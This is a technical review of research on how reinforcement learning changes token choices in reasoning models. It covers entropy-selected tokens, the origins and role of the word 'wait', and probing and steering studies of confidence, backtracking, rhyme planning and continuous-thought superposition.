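If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in a correct solution more likely, given the tokens before it, and every token in a wrong solution less likely, so a useless "wait" in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

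Over many solutions, much of this undeserved credit cancels out. In a basic version of the method, which leaves out the standard deviation, the expected change in the score of token v after a given prefix is proportional to:

p(v) × [f(v) − F]

As before, F is the pass rate before token v, f(v) is the pass rate after it, and p(v) is its probability. For the first word in the toy tree, the expected change is 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 for "No" and 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24 for "Yes", so training moves probability from "Yes" to "No". The expected change is zero for the three words that can follow "Yes", despite the high entropy there, because all three lead to a wrong answer.

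With only two options, the change is p(1 − p) times the difference between their pass rates. This is close to zero wherever the model is almost certain, even if the pass rates differ greatly. A single round of training can therefore change a choice substantially only where the model is undecided and the options have different pass rates.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. The entropy, calculated with natural logarithms instead of bits, was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%. A 60–40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of almost exactly 0.672, so the model was more certain at four out of five tokens than the toy model is about its first word.

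Frequent words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest average entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but they selected these tokens by entropy alone, without resampling to see whether the answers changed.

They then trained three base models by RL in two ways. One version learned from all tokens, and the other only from the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. Each arrow in the table goes from the all-token version to the 20% version.

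| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | +37% |

The gain grew with the size of the model. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens, it did much worse than when they trained it on all tokens. They conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the improvement from RL. They suggest that restricting training to these tokens helps larger models because it keeps them trying varied solutions for longer.

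Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, added a control that weakens part of this argument. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 33.7% on four mathematics benchmarks when they trained it on a random 20% of tokens, and 34.4% when they trained it on either all tokens or only high-entropy tokens. This difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. All tokens in a solution share the same advantage, so a random fifth of them gives a noisier estimate of the same overall update.

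The success of training on a fifth of the tokens therefore does not show that high-entropy tokens are special in a model of this size. The poor result with the other 80% is better evidence, because that 80% includes no high-entropy tokens, while a random fifth of the text still includes a fifth of them. The control used only the smallest of the three models, so it does not explain the gains in the larger ones.

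### Why high entropy is not enough

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate choices of strategy from choices of wording, which can also have high entropy. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted every token in a phrase from these groups as a planning token.

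Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Both can be true because planning tokens are rare. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 40 planning tokens, and 24 of them are among the 300 tokens with the highest entropy. Those 24 are 60% of the planning tokens but only 8% of the high-entropy tokens.

The exact percentage depends on the list of phrases. The researchers did not intend the list to be complete, so it probably misses some planning, and a common phrase is not always a strategic one. The finding also does not show that the other 90% of high-entropy tokens are unimportant. In the electricity problem, an opening bracket changed the distribution of answers even though it is not a planning phrase. Neither entropy nor a list of planning phrases can replace resampling as a test for forks.

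Wang, Xu and colleagues also gave planning tokens extra credit during RL. An advantage of 1 became 1.2 and an advantage of −1 became −0.8, so the change favoured planning phrases in both right and wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9% after ordinary RL, and 89.0% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than with ordinary RL on four of six benchmarks and worse on the other two. The researchers did not test the same extra credit on randomly chosen tokens, so the benefit may not depend on planning.

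Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 57.4% on MATH-500 when trained with a bonus for high entropy at every token, compared with 77.6% after ordinary RL. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that the highest-entropy tokens often lie close together, which is a problem for programs that branch at them. Forcing the branching points apart raised the reported pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3.

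### How few tokens RL changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) directly examined what RL had changed in versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At each position in texts written by the RL-trained models, the team compared the next-token distributions of the RL model and the base model. The measure of difference is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. If the probabilities of two tokens shifted from 60% and 40% to 20% and 80%, the difference would be 0.09.

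The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one RL recipe, and at more than 98% with a more restrictive one. At the positions that changed, RL mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

To test whether these few changes mattered, the team let the base model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones sampled from the RL model. Accuracy rose towards the RL model's as the number of replacements grew. In the reverse experiment, a similarly small number of tokens from the base model lowered the RL model's accuracy to the base model's level. This is much stronger evidence than entropy, because the team changed the tokens and measured the effect on accuracy.

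Studies differ on how closely these changes follow entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the size of the change, and 70% of the total change occurred at the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. Its sample had only 2,048 tokens, all from mathematics problems. The Qwen Pilot Team found that the more restrictive recipe mainly changed uncertain predictions, while the less restrictive one also changed many of the base model's confident predictions. Small changes can add up to a large one over repeated rounds of training.

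A token's identity poorly predicted whether RL had changed the distribution at its position. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, but the distributions before and after RL hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

RL also mostly preserves the positions where a model is uncertain. After Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with RL, 87% of its highest-entropy positions were the same as the base model's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In these experiments, RL mostly changed what a model did where it was already uncertain.

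### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the best-known account of "wait" in training, describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew much longer.

In one problem, an intermediate version of the model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides and rearranging, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The paper's excerpt ends before the final answer, so readers cannot tell whether the second attempt succeeded.

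DeepSeek-AI also reported that the model suddenly began using "wait" more often during training, and presented this as a sign that it had developed a new way of reasoning. The word was almost absent early on and became much more frequent after about step 8,000. But at step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. According to Kou and colleagues, the original word counts were not adjusted for length. Longer responses would therefore have raised the count even if the model had used the word at the same rate, but they cannot fully explain the rise, because the word was almost absent before.

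The base model may also have learned "wait" from its training data. DeepSeek-AI did not deliberately include text written by other models, but found that some web pages in the data contained many answers from OpenAI models. It says the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". To show that RL introduced the word, one would need to know how often the base model wrote it before RL.

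### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues measured this in models whose developers released both the base and trained versions. They counted "wait" in solutions to MATH-500 problems and traced 120 models in all. These counts do not rely on a judge, unlike their inconclusive test of "Wait," against "Next,".

Their main comparison covers 18 RL runs, each started directly from a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens.

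The table shows some of these runs along with other kinds of training.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL, base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, base without the word | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL, base without the word | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
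| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | RL, base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL, base with the word | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy, but the first wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens and the second about three times per thousand tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy gain looks larger partly because its prompt format made the base model score unusually low.

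A model can therefore become much better at mathematics without learning to write "wait", though it may still need to reconsider its work. In the researchers' own runs, the models did not replace the missing word with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check", but they did begin sentences with "however", which can introduce a correction. Kou and colleagues stress that they measured a word and not the behaviour it may accompany.

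The exception was General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same training recipe left the word below the threshold in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base model had already learned the word from reasoning-rich training data but seldom produced it until RL made it more frequent, although they could not inspect the data to check.

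In most other cases, models learned to use "wait" from training data. In OLMo-3, the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and RL in which the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Of 14 models whose base versions did not use the word, 13 came to use it regularly after training on reasoning traces. The other used "but" and "perhaps" far more often.

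This evidence is observational. It links the word's appearance to a stage of training in which many things changed at once, and it does not identify the texts responsible. In a small check, human annotators judged only 15 of 27 uses of "wait" from the end of OLMo-3's mid-training to be reflective, so even there, counting the word does not measure how often the model reconsiders.

### How RL can multiply or erase the word

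When a base model already used "wait", RL sometimes made it much more frequent. In the OLMo-3 run, its frequency peaked at 17 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, then fell to about 12. The model also came to use the word differently. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, including "Wait, is that correct?", while the final version wrote it 36 times in a somewhat longer solution, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which expresses no doubt.

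The increase depended on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran 400 steps of their own RL from the same OLMo-3 base model, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the developers' run, the rate had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by step 400. RL changed the rate little in OLMo-3 models that had first learned from reasoning traces. The rate rose from 3.9 to 4.5 per 1,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 4.5 to 4.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

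In a more controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with "Wait,", which raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the word did not occur once in three million tokens, although the researchers had predicted that RL would increase its rate further. By then, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

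The word "wait" disappeared during RL even when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The shorter limit alone therefore doesn't explain the disappearance, although it did favour shorter solutions, since almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses were cut off and earned no reward. Under the higher limit, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. A model that had learned to begin sentences with "Next," instead reached 66.6% under the same limit, so the model gained about as much from RL whether or not it had first learned to use "wait".

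This does not show that RL generally penalizes reconsideration. The solutions used for fine-tuning were short and already correct, so "wait" may have opened sentences without introducing a correction. In the original experiment, RL also reduced the rate of "Next," to 12% of its original level in a model fine-tuned to write that word. RL might preserve a word that regularly led to successful corrections.

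These results suggest that, in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero "aha moment", RL may simply have increased the frequency of a word the base model already used, as it did in OLMo-3. RL may also have taught the model when to recheck a solution, but the increase in "wait"s alone does not show that. Given the General-Reasoner exception, it is also possible that the base model used "wait" very rarely and RL brought it into regular use.

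### "Wait" as an error alarm

Even if RL does not introduce "wait", it can change what the word indicates about a solution. Kou and colleagues tested this by treating "wait" as an alarm for errors. For each problem, they prepared a partial solution with only correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both, and a program recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is how often "wait" appeared after a partial solution with an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appeared after a correct one.

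Two measures from signal detection theory separate how well an alarm distinguishes errors from how readily it sounds:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A higher d′ means the alarm separates errors from correct steps better, and a lower c means it sounds more readily whether or not the step is an error.

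| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, z is −0.07 for the hit rate and −0.85 for the false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 0.77. After RL, the word was more common after correct steps but also a better sign of an error. Kou and colleagues had expected its connection with errors to weaken as it became more frequent.

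Even if "wait" is more likely after an error than after correct work, most instances of it can still follow correct work when errors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 partial solutions contain an error. After RL, "wait" would follow about 74 of those 100 and 229 of the 900 without an error, so only 24% of its appearances would follow an error. For the base model, the figure would be 21%.

The change also depended on the training. In the two OLMo-3 models trained on reasoning traces before RL, the researchers measured "wait" together with similar markers. The 7-billion-parameter model's sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02, and its criterion hardly changed. In the 32-billion-parameter model, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86, and the criterion rose from −0.20 to −0.05, so the markers appeared a little less readily.

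The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted, and it does not show whether "wait" led the model to correct them. Each series of released versions comes from a single training run. Kou and colleagues did not test the largest current models, languages other than English or subjects outside mathematics in their RL runs. Within those limits, "wait" was a weak sign of an error in one version of a model and a stronger sign in another, so anyone who uses it to detect errors has to measure its reliability separately for each version.

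## What a model's hidden states show about alternatives

The text a model writes contains only the sampled tokens, so researchers look for signs of other continuations in the model's hidden states (also called hidden vectors).

They have two main tools. One is the **probe**, the kind of classifier that Boppana and colleagues used to predict final answers. The other is **steering**, which means adding a fixed vector, called a direction, to the hidden vectors while the model writes, and measuring how the text changes. Researchers often find a direction by taking a difference in means:

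direction = average vector in examples with a property − average vector in examples without it

If hidden vectors had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) shortly before "wait" and (1, 2) elsewhere, the direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, −1). Real hidden vectors have thousands of numbers.

A probe can show that the vectors contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover the number of tokens written so far from a vector, even if that number never affects the answer. Steering shows that changing the vectors changes the text, but the added vector may be unlike anything that occurs when the model runs normally. Good evidence that a model weighs alternatives would show that its vectors hold at least two options at once and that the outcome depends on how they compare.

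### Features just before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, together with the base model it came from. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that represents the hidden vectors of both models as combinations of directions from a shared list of 32,768. Only a few of these directions, called features, are active at any token. One feature was active at full stops at the end of a reasoning trace.

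To find the features that matter for "wait", the researchers cut 620 traces just before the word first appeared. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to its probability:

contribution of a feature = P("wait") − P("wait" with that feature set to zero)

Removing every feature in turn would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a linear approximation to estimate the effect of removing each one. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. These features are present when the model runs normally, so the results are approximate evidence that the model uses them to compute the probability of "wait".

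The researchers then steered the model with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, always using the same prompt, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Features that favoured "wait" often made the model repeat the word over and over, so they may do little more than promote it. Features that normally lowered its probability had more varied effects. Depending on the feature and the sign of the change, the model went back to its initial approach, recalled loosely related facts, expressed uncertainty, concluded, or double-checked its answer.

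Some of these texts look more like breakdowns than reasoning. One repeats "I don't know" many times, and another drifts into news about the US government. The examples used strengths of 1 to 1.5, so the added vector was up to one and a half times as long as the hidden vector. Adding the features that favour "wait" even delayed the next "wait" slightly on average, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly.

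They also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole text lowered its quality. With the three features that normally lower the probability of "wait", accuracy was 79%, 81% and 84%, all within chance variation of the unsteered result. With the fourth, which raises it, accuracy fell to 61%. The median response became 21% to 45% longer, so steering made the model write more without clearly improving its answers.

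### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in the same reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 reasoning traces. They ran both models on the traces and calculated a direction from each model's hidden vectors. The most effective directions came from vectors 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

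Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The reasoning model's own direction had about the same effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). Neither direction made the base model write these words.

Ward and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning traces gave a new role to a direction that already existed. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that most models pick up "wait" from such traces. But Ward and colleagues counted only "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed any reconsideration the base model expressed in other words.

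Any large disturbance might make a reasoning model write "wait", so the researchers compared the direction with five other changes:

- adding the model's average hidden vector
- adding random noise
- amplifying the existing hidden vectors
- adding a direction for deductive steps
- adding a direction for setting up the problem

The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect than any of these. But random noise also made "wait" more common while the text stayed coherent. The model may therefore sometimes write "wait" in response to many kinds of unusual hidden vectors, but the researchers did not investigate this.

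The direction might also have worked by directly making words such as "wait" more likely. To check, the researchers calculated which tokens the direction favours, using the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into token scores. The base model's direction did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour such words, but steering with them worked less well. The more effective direction therefore seems to work by changing the model's later calculations.

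Adding the same direction can trigger backtracking, but its presence does not reliably predict backtracking. It was present at many tokens, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals the model combines. They studied only one reasoning model.

### Confidence after a proposed answer

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters do after proposing an answer. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it about five to nine times before they stopped. The next token was a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" after less than 2% of final proposals and 52% to 62% of earlier ones.

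After each proposal, the researchers added a sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden vector for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ones to get a confidence direction. For comparison, they calculated a commitment direction from the difference between last proposals and earlier ones.

They tested both directions on 500 other proposals by adding or subtracting each one at the proposal's last token. The table's middle columns show the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a backtracking word comes next. The last column shows how far the same kind of direction could move the model's stated confidence on the 0–9 scale, from one extreme to the other.

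| Model | Direction | Subtracted | Added | Movement in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Confidence | +36.1 | −22.4 | 4.7 |
| | Commitment | +25.8 | −29.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +42.3 | −22.2 | 4.3 |
| | Commitment | +39.9 | −24.2 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40.3 | −34.1 | 6.1 |
| | Commitment | +43.2 | −38.2 | 0.6 |

The commitment direction came from the difference between stopping and continuing, so its effect on backtracking words is unsurprising. The confidence direction came from a different task but had a similar effect on those words. The commitment direction, however, hardly changed the model's stated confidence.

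Models usually report more confidence later in a trace, so the confidence direction could just reflect position. When Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction using high and low ratings from similar positions, it kept 89% of its effect on backtracking words. They also built a direction from the probability of a backtracking word. This direction changed that probability more than the confidence direction did but barely affected stated confidence, which suggests that the confidence direction doesn't just measure which word comes next.

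The effect lasted beyond the next token. Adding the direction at every token after an earlier proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. This fits the observation that the models mostly kept proposing the same answer, because ending the repetitions sooner does not change that answer.

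Steering from the start may be riskier than steering later. On AIME 2026, adding a little confidence throughout lowered Olmo 3's accuracy from 80.8% to 75.8%, while starting after 5,000 tokens lowered it only to 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that too much confidence early removes useful backtracking. The larger drop is about six answers out of 120, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers also compared the direction with changes to the text. They took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and added either a confident sentence or a neutral one. This is the reverse of inserting "wait". The table shows, in percentage points, the increase in the share of continuations in which the model ended its thinking within 128 tokens.

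| Model | Neutral sentence | Confident sentence | Confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +6.2 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +18.2 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +23.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

The neutral sentence alone had 39% to 67% of the confident sentence's effect. The remaining difference shows that the sentence's meaning also affected when the model stopped thinking.

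It is less clear how much the models rely on the confidence direction when nobody steers them. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, hidden vectors tended to have a larger component in this direction at the last proposal, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, although the component was still related to the probability of a backtracking word. Cheng and colleagues say that their steering results do not guarantee that models naturally use the direction to the same extent.

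A model's confidence in one answer could rise and fall without its hidden vectors representing any rival answer, so changes in confidence don't show that the model is comparing answers. High confidence also doesn't mean that an answer is right. In Theron's experiment, models' confidence ratings hardly fell when they made mistakes.

### Predicting answers the model has not reached

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked more directly for alternatives in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. They used Forking Paths Analysis, which resamples from each token, to measure the outcome distribution throughout ten texts. They then trained a probe to predict this distribution from the hidden vector at each token.

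A probe could succeed using only what is obvious from the text. To control for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the hidden vectors of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text. They measured both probes' errors with the formula used for counterfactual importance, which gives zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden vectors | 0.11 |
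| Gemma's hidden vectors | 0.19 |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Giving every answer the same probability | 1.53 |

Most of the information was therefore available to another model that read the text. Zur and colleagues take the difference between 0.11 and 0.19 as a sign that Llama's vectors contain further information about what it will do. But Gemma is the smaller model, so its vectors may represent the text less well. The sample was also small, at ten texts. If the probe trained on tokens close to the test tokens, its task may have been easy, because the outcome distribution often changes little from one token to the next.

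Even a probe that perfectly predicted how often a model reaches each answer would not show whether the model represents the paths to those answers. Suppose a probe can predict from a hidden vector that 60% of continuations will end in answer B and 40% in answer D. The vector could contain a plan for reaching each answer, or it could encode a feature of the unfinished solution that happens to lead to B more often.

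Zur and colleagues also steered the model on four questions that it answered inconsistently. In one, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114, the model wrote "loss" in a sentence about what to calculate next, and most continuations from that point gave a 3% loss as the answer.

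Zur and colleagues calculated a direction from 500 texts that ended in the right answer and 500 that did not. Steering the model by adding this direction before token 114 often led to the right answer, but steering it later almost never did. Across positions in this text, steering worked better where the right answer was already more likely, with a correlation of 0.57. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. They conclude that steering works best while alternative paths are still available.

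Steering could have a larger effect on undecided answers for a simpler reason, even if the language model had no separate representation of the other paths. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as adding a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of a behaviour. A formula based on this assumption predicted very accurately how language models answered questions in the role of different personalities. If the same rule applies here, adding 2 to the log odds would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%.

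Activation patching, which moves a hidden vector from one run of a model into another, is a stronger test of whether the model uses the information in that vector. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the correct answer could be recovered from the hidden vectors of a written solution that ended in a wrong answer. The vectors can therefore contain enough information for the model to reach an answer that it did not give. This does not show that the model compared the two answers before it wrote the wrong one.

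### Preparing for a later word

When a model writes the second line of a rhyme, it may already have information about the word that will end the line. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included base and instruction-tuned models, and none had special training in planning.

The researchers collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight". They calculated the difference between the mean hidden states for lines with different rhymes, then added that difference to the model's hidden state at just one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

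In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered with a direction for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as reliably as the models normally rhymed, except in two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

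In a second test, the researchers checked whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line, which had set the rhyme, and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. After steering, it tended to choose a word with the new rhyme instead.

The same method worked on questions whose answers begin with different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, adding a direction for one noun at the question mark changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

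Maar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model without steering but gave two heads the values recorded from a run with steering. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and new continuations. Both heads drew on the end of the first line. This is better evidence than a probe provides that the model uses information about the rhyme, because it identifies a route by which that information reaches later words. However, the experiment traced the effect of an added direction, in only one model and four couplets.

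The results are evidence against the idea that language models never prepare for later words. But a model could produce these results without generating possible endings and comparing them. The probability of "an" depends on what is likely to follow it, as with the first word in the toy tree, and training can build this dependence into the model's calculations.

A model can also prepare for one rhyme without weighing others. An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Maar and colleagues summarise, came closer to finding competing options. When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the word the model was preparing to rhyme with, it more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. "Habit" could have been an option from the start, or it could have emerged only after "rabbit" was suppressed. Maar and colleagues note that the evidence consists of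 a few examples from a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Several paths in one hidden vector

A language model normally selects one token at each step. Some experimental models instead feed their last hidden vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. The best-known version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In principle, one such vector can represent several branches of a search at once, which researchers call superposition.

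Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could solve a simple search problem. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination it can reach. In their construction, each point has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If n points are within c steps of the start, the continuous thought after c steps is:

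thought c = (1/√n) × the sum of the vectors of those n points

Suppose the links are A → B, A → C, C → D and E → F. The model starts at A and has to choose between D and F. After one step, the thought combines A, B and C. After two, it is half the sum of the vectors for A, B, C and D. The model compares this thought with each destination by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. This gives 0.5 for D and 0 for F, so it chooses D. A model that writes out its search has to name B or C first, and if it names B, it reaches a dead end and has to go back.

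Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem this way in no more steps than the largest distance between two connected points. The fastest known method that uses written tokens needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points, although they do not prove that a faster one is impossible.

A two-layer model trained from scratch on problems of three or four steps was almost always right when it reasoned in continuous thoughts. With written steps, the same model was right about 75% of the time and a 12-layer model 83% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two-layer model's continuous thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable points than to those of other points. They included branches other than the correct path, although the training data had contained only the correct path for each problem.

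Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether this happens in models that first learned to write ordinary text. They began by applying Soft Thinking, a method that requires no extra training, to the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The method feeds in a mixture of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Replacing a mixture with its most likely token hardly changed the hidden vectors, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals.

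This is partly because the mixtures usually consisted almost entirely of one token. When the model was uncertain, it was often choosing between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than lines of reasoning. Even when the researchers mixed several tokens in equal parts in another model, Pythia-1B, its last layers concentrated the probability on a few tokens. This tendency developed gradually as the model learned to predict the next token.

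They then examined small language models fine-tuned with the Coconut method. To test whether these models used their continuous thoughts, they removed the thoughts and had the models answer immediately. They did the same with models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task.

| Model | Accuracy with continuous thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
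| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models did not need their continuous thoughts to produce the answer. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading candidate before the first continuous thought and remained so throughout. Researchers could read the answer from the model's continuous thoughts, but the model had apparently learned to find it directly from the question.

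The models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts, which gave substantial probability to several possible next points as well as the correct one. This supports the findings of Zhu and colleagues for small models that learn only this task. Without their thoughts, the models scored 13.8% and 34.1%, which is worse than guessing between the two destinations, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted the models in other ways too. The test therefore shows that the models needed their thoughts, but not how much of the benefit came from holding several branches.

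A larger model with a different design shows signs of switching between answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so researchers can read a provisional answer after each one. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread probability over several options and then concentrated it on one. In 32% of cases it later moved away from its leading option, and the paper reports that this improved accuracy by 34%.

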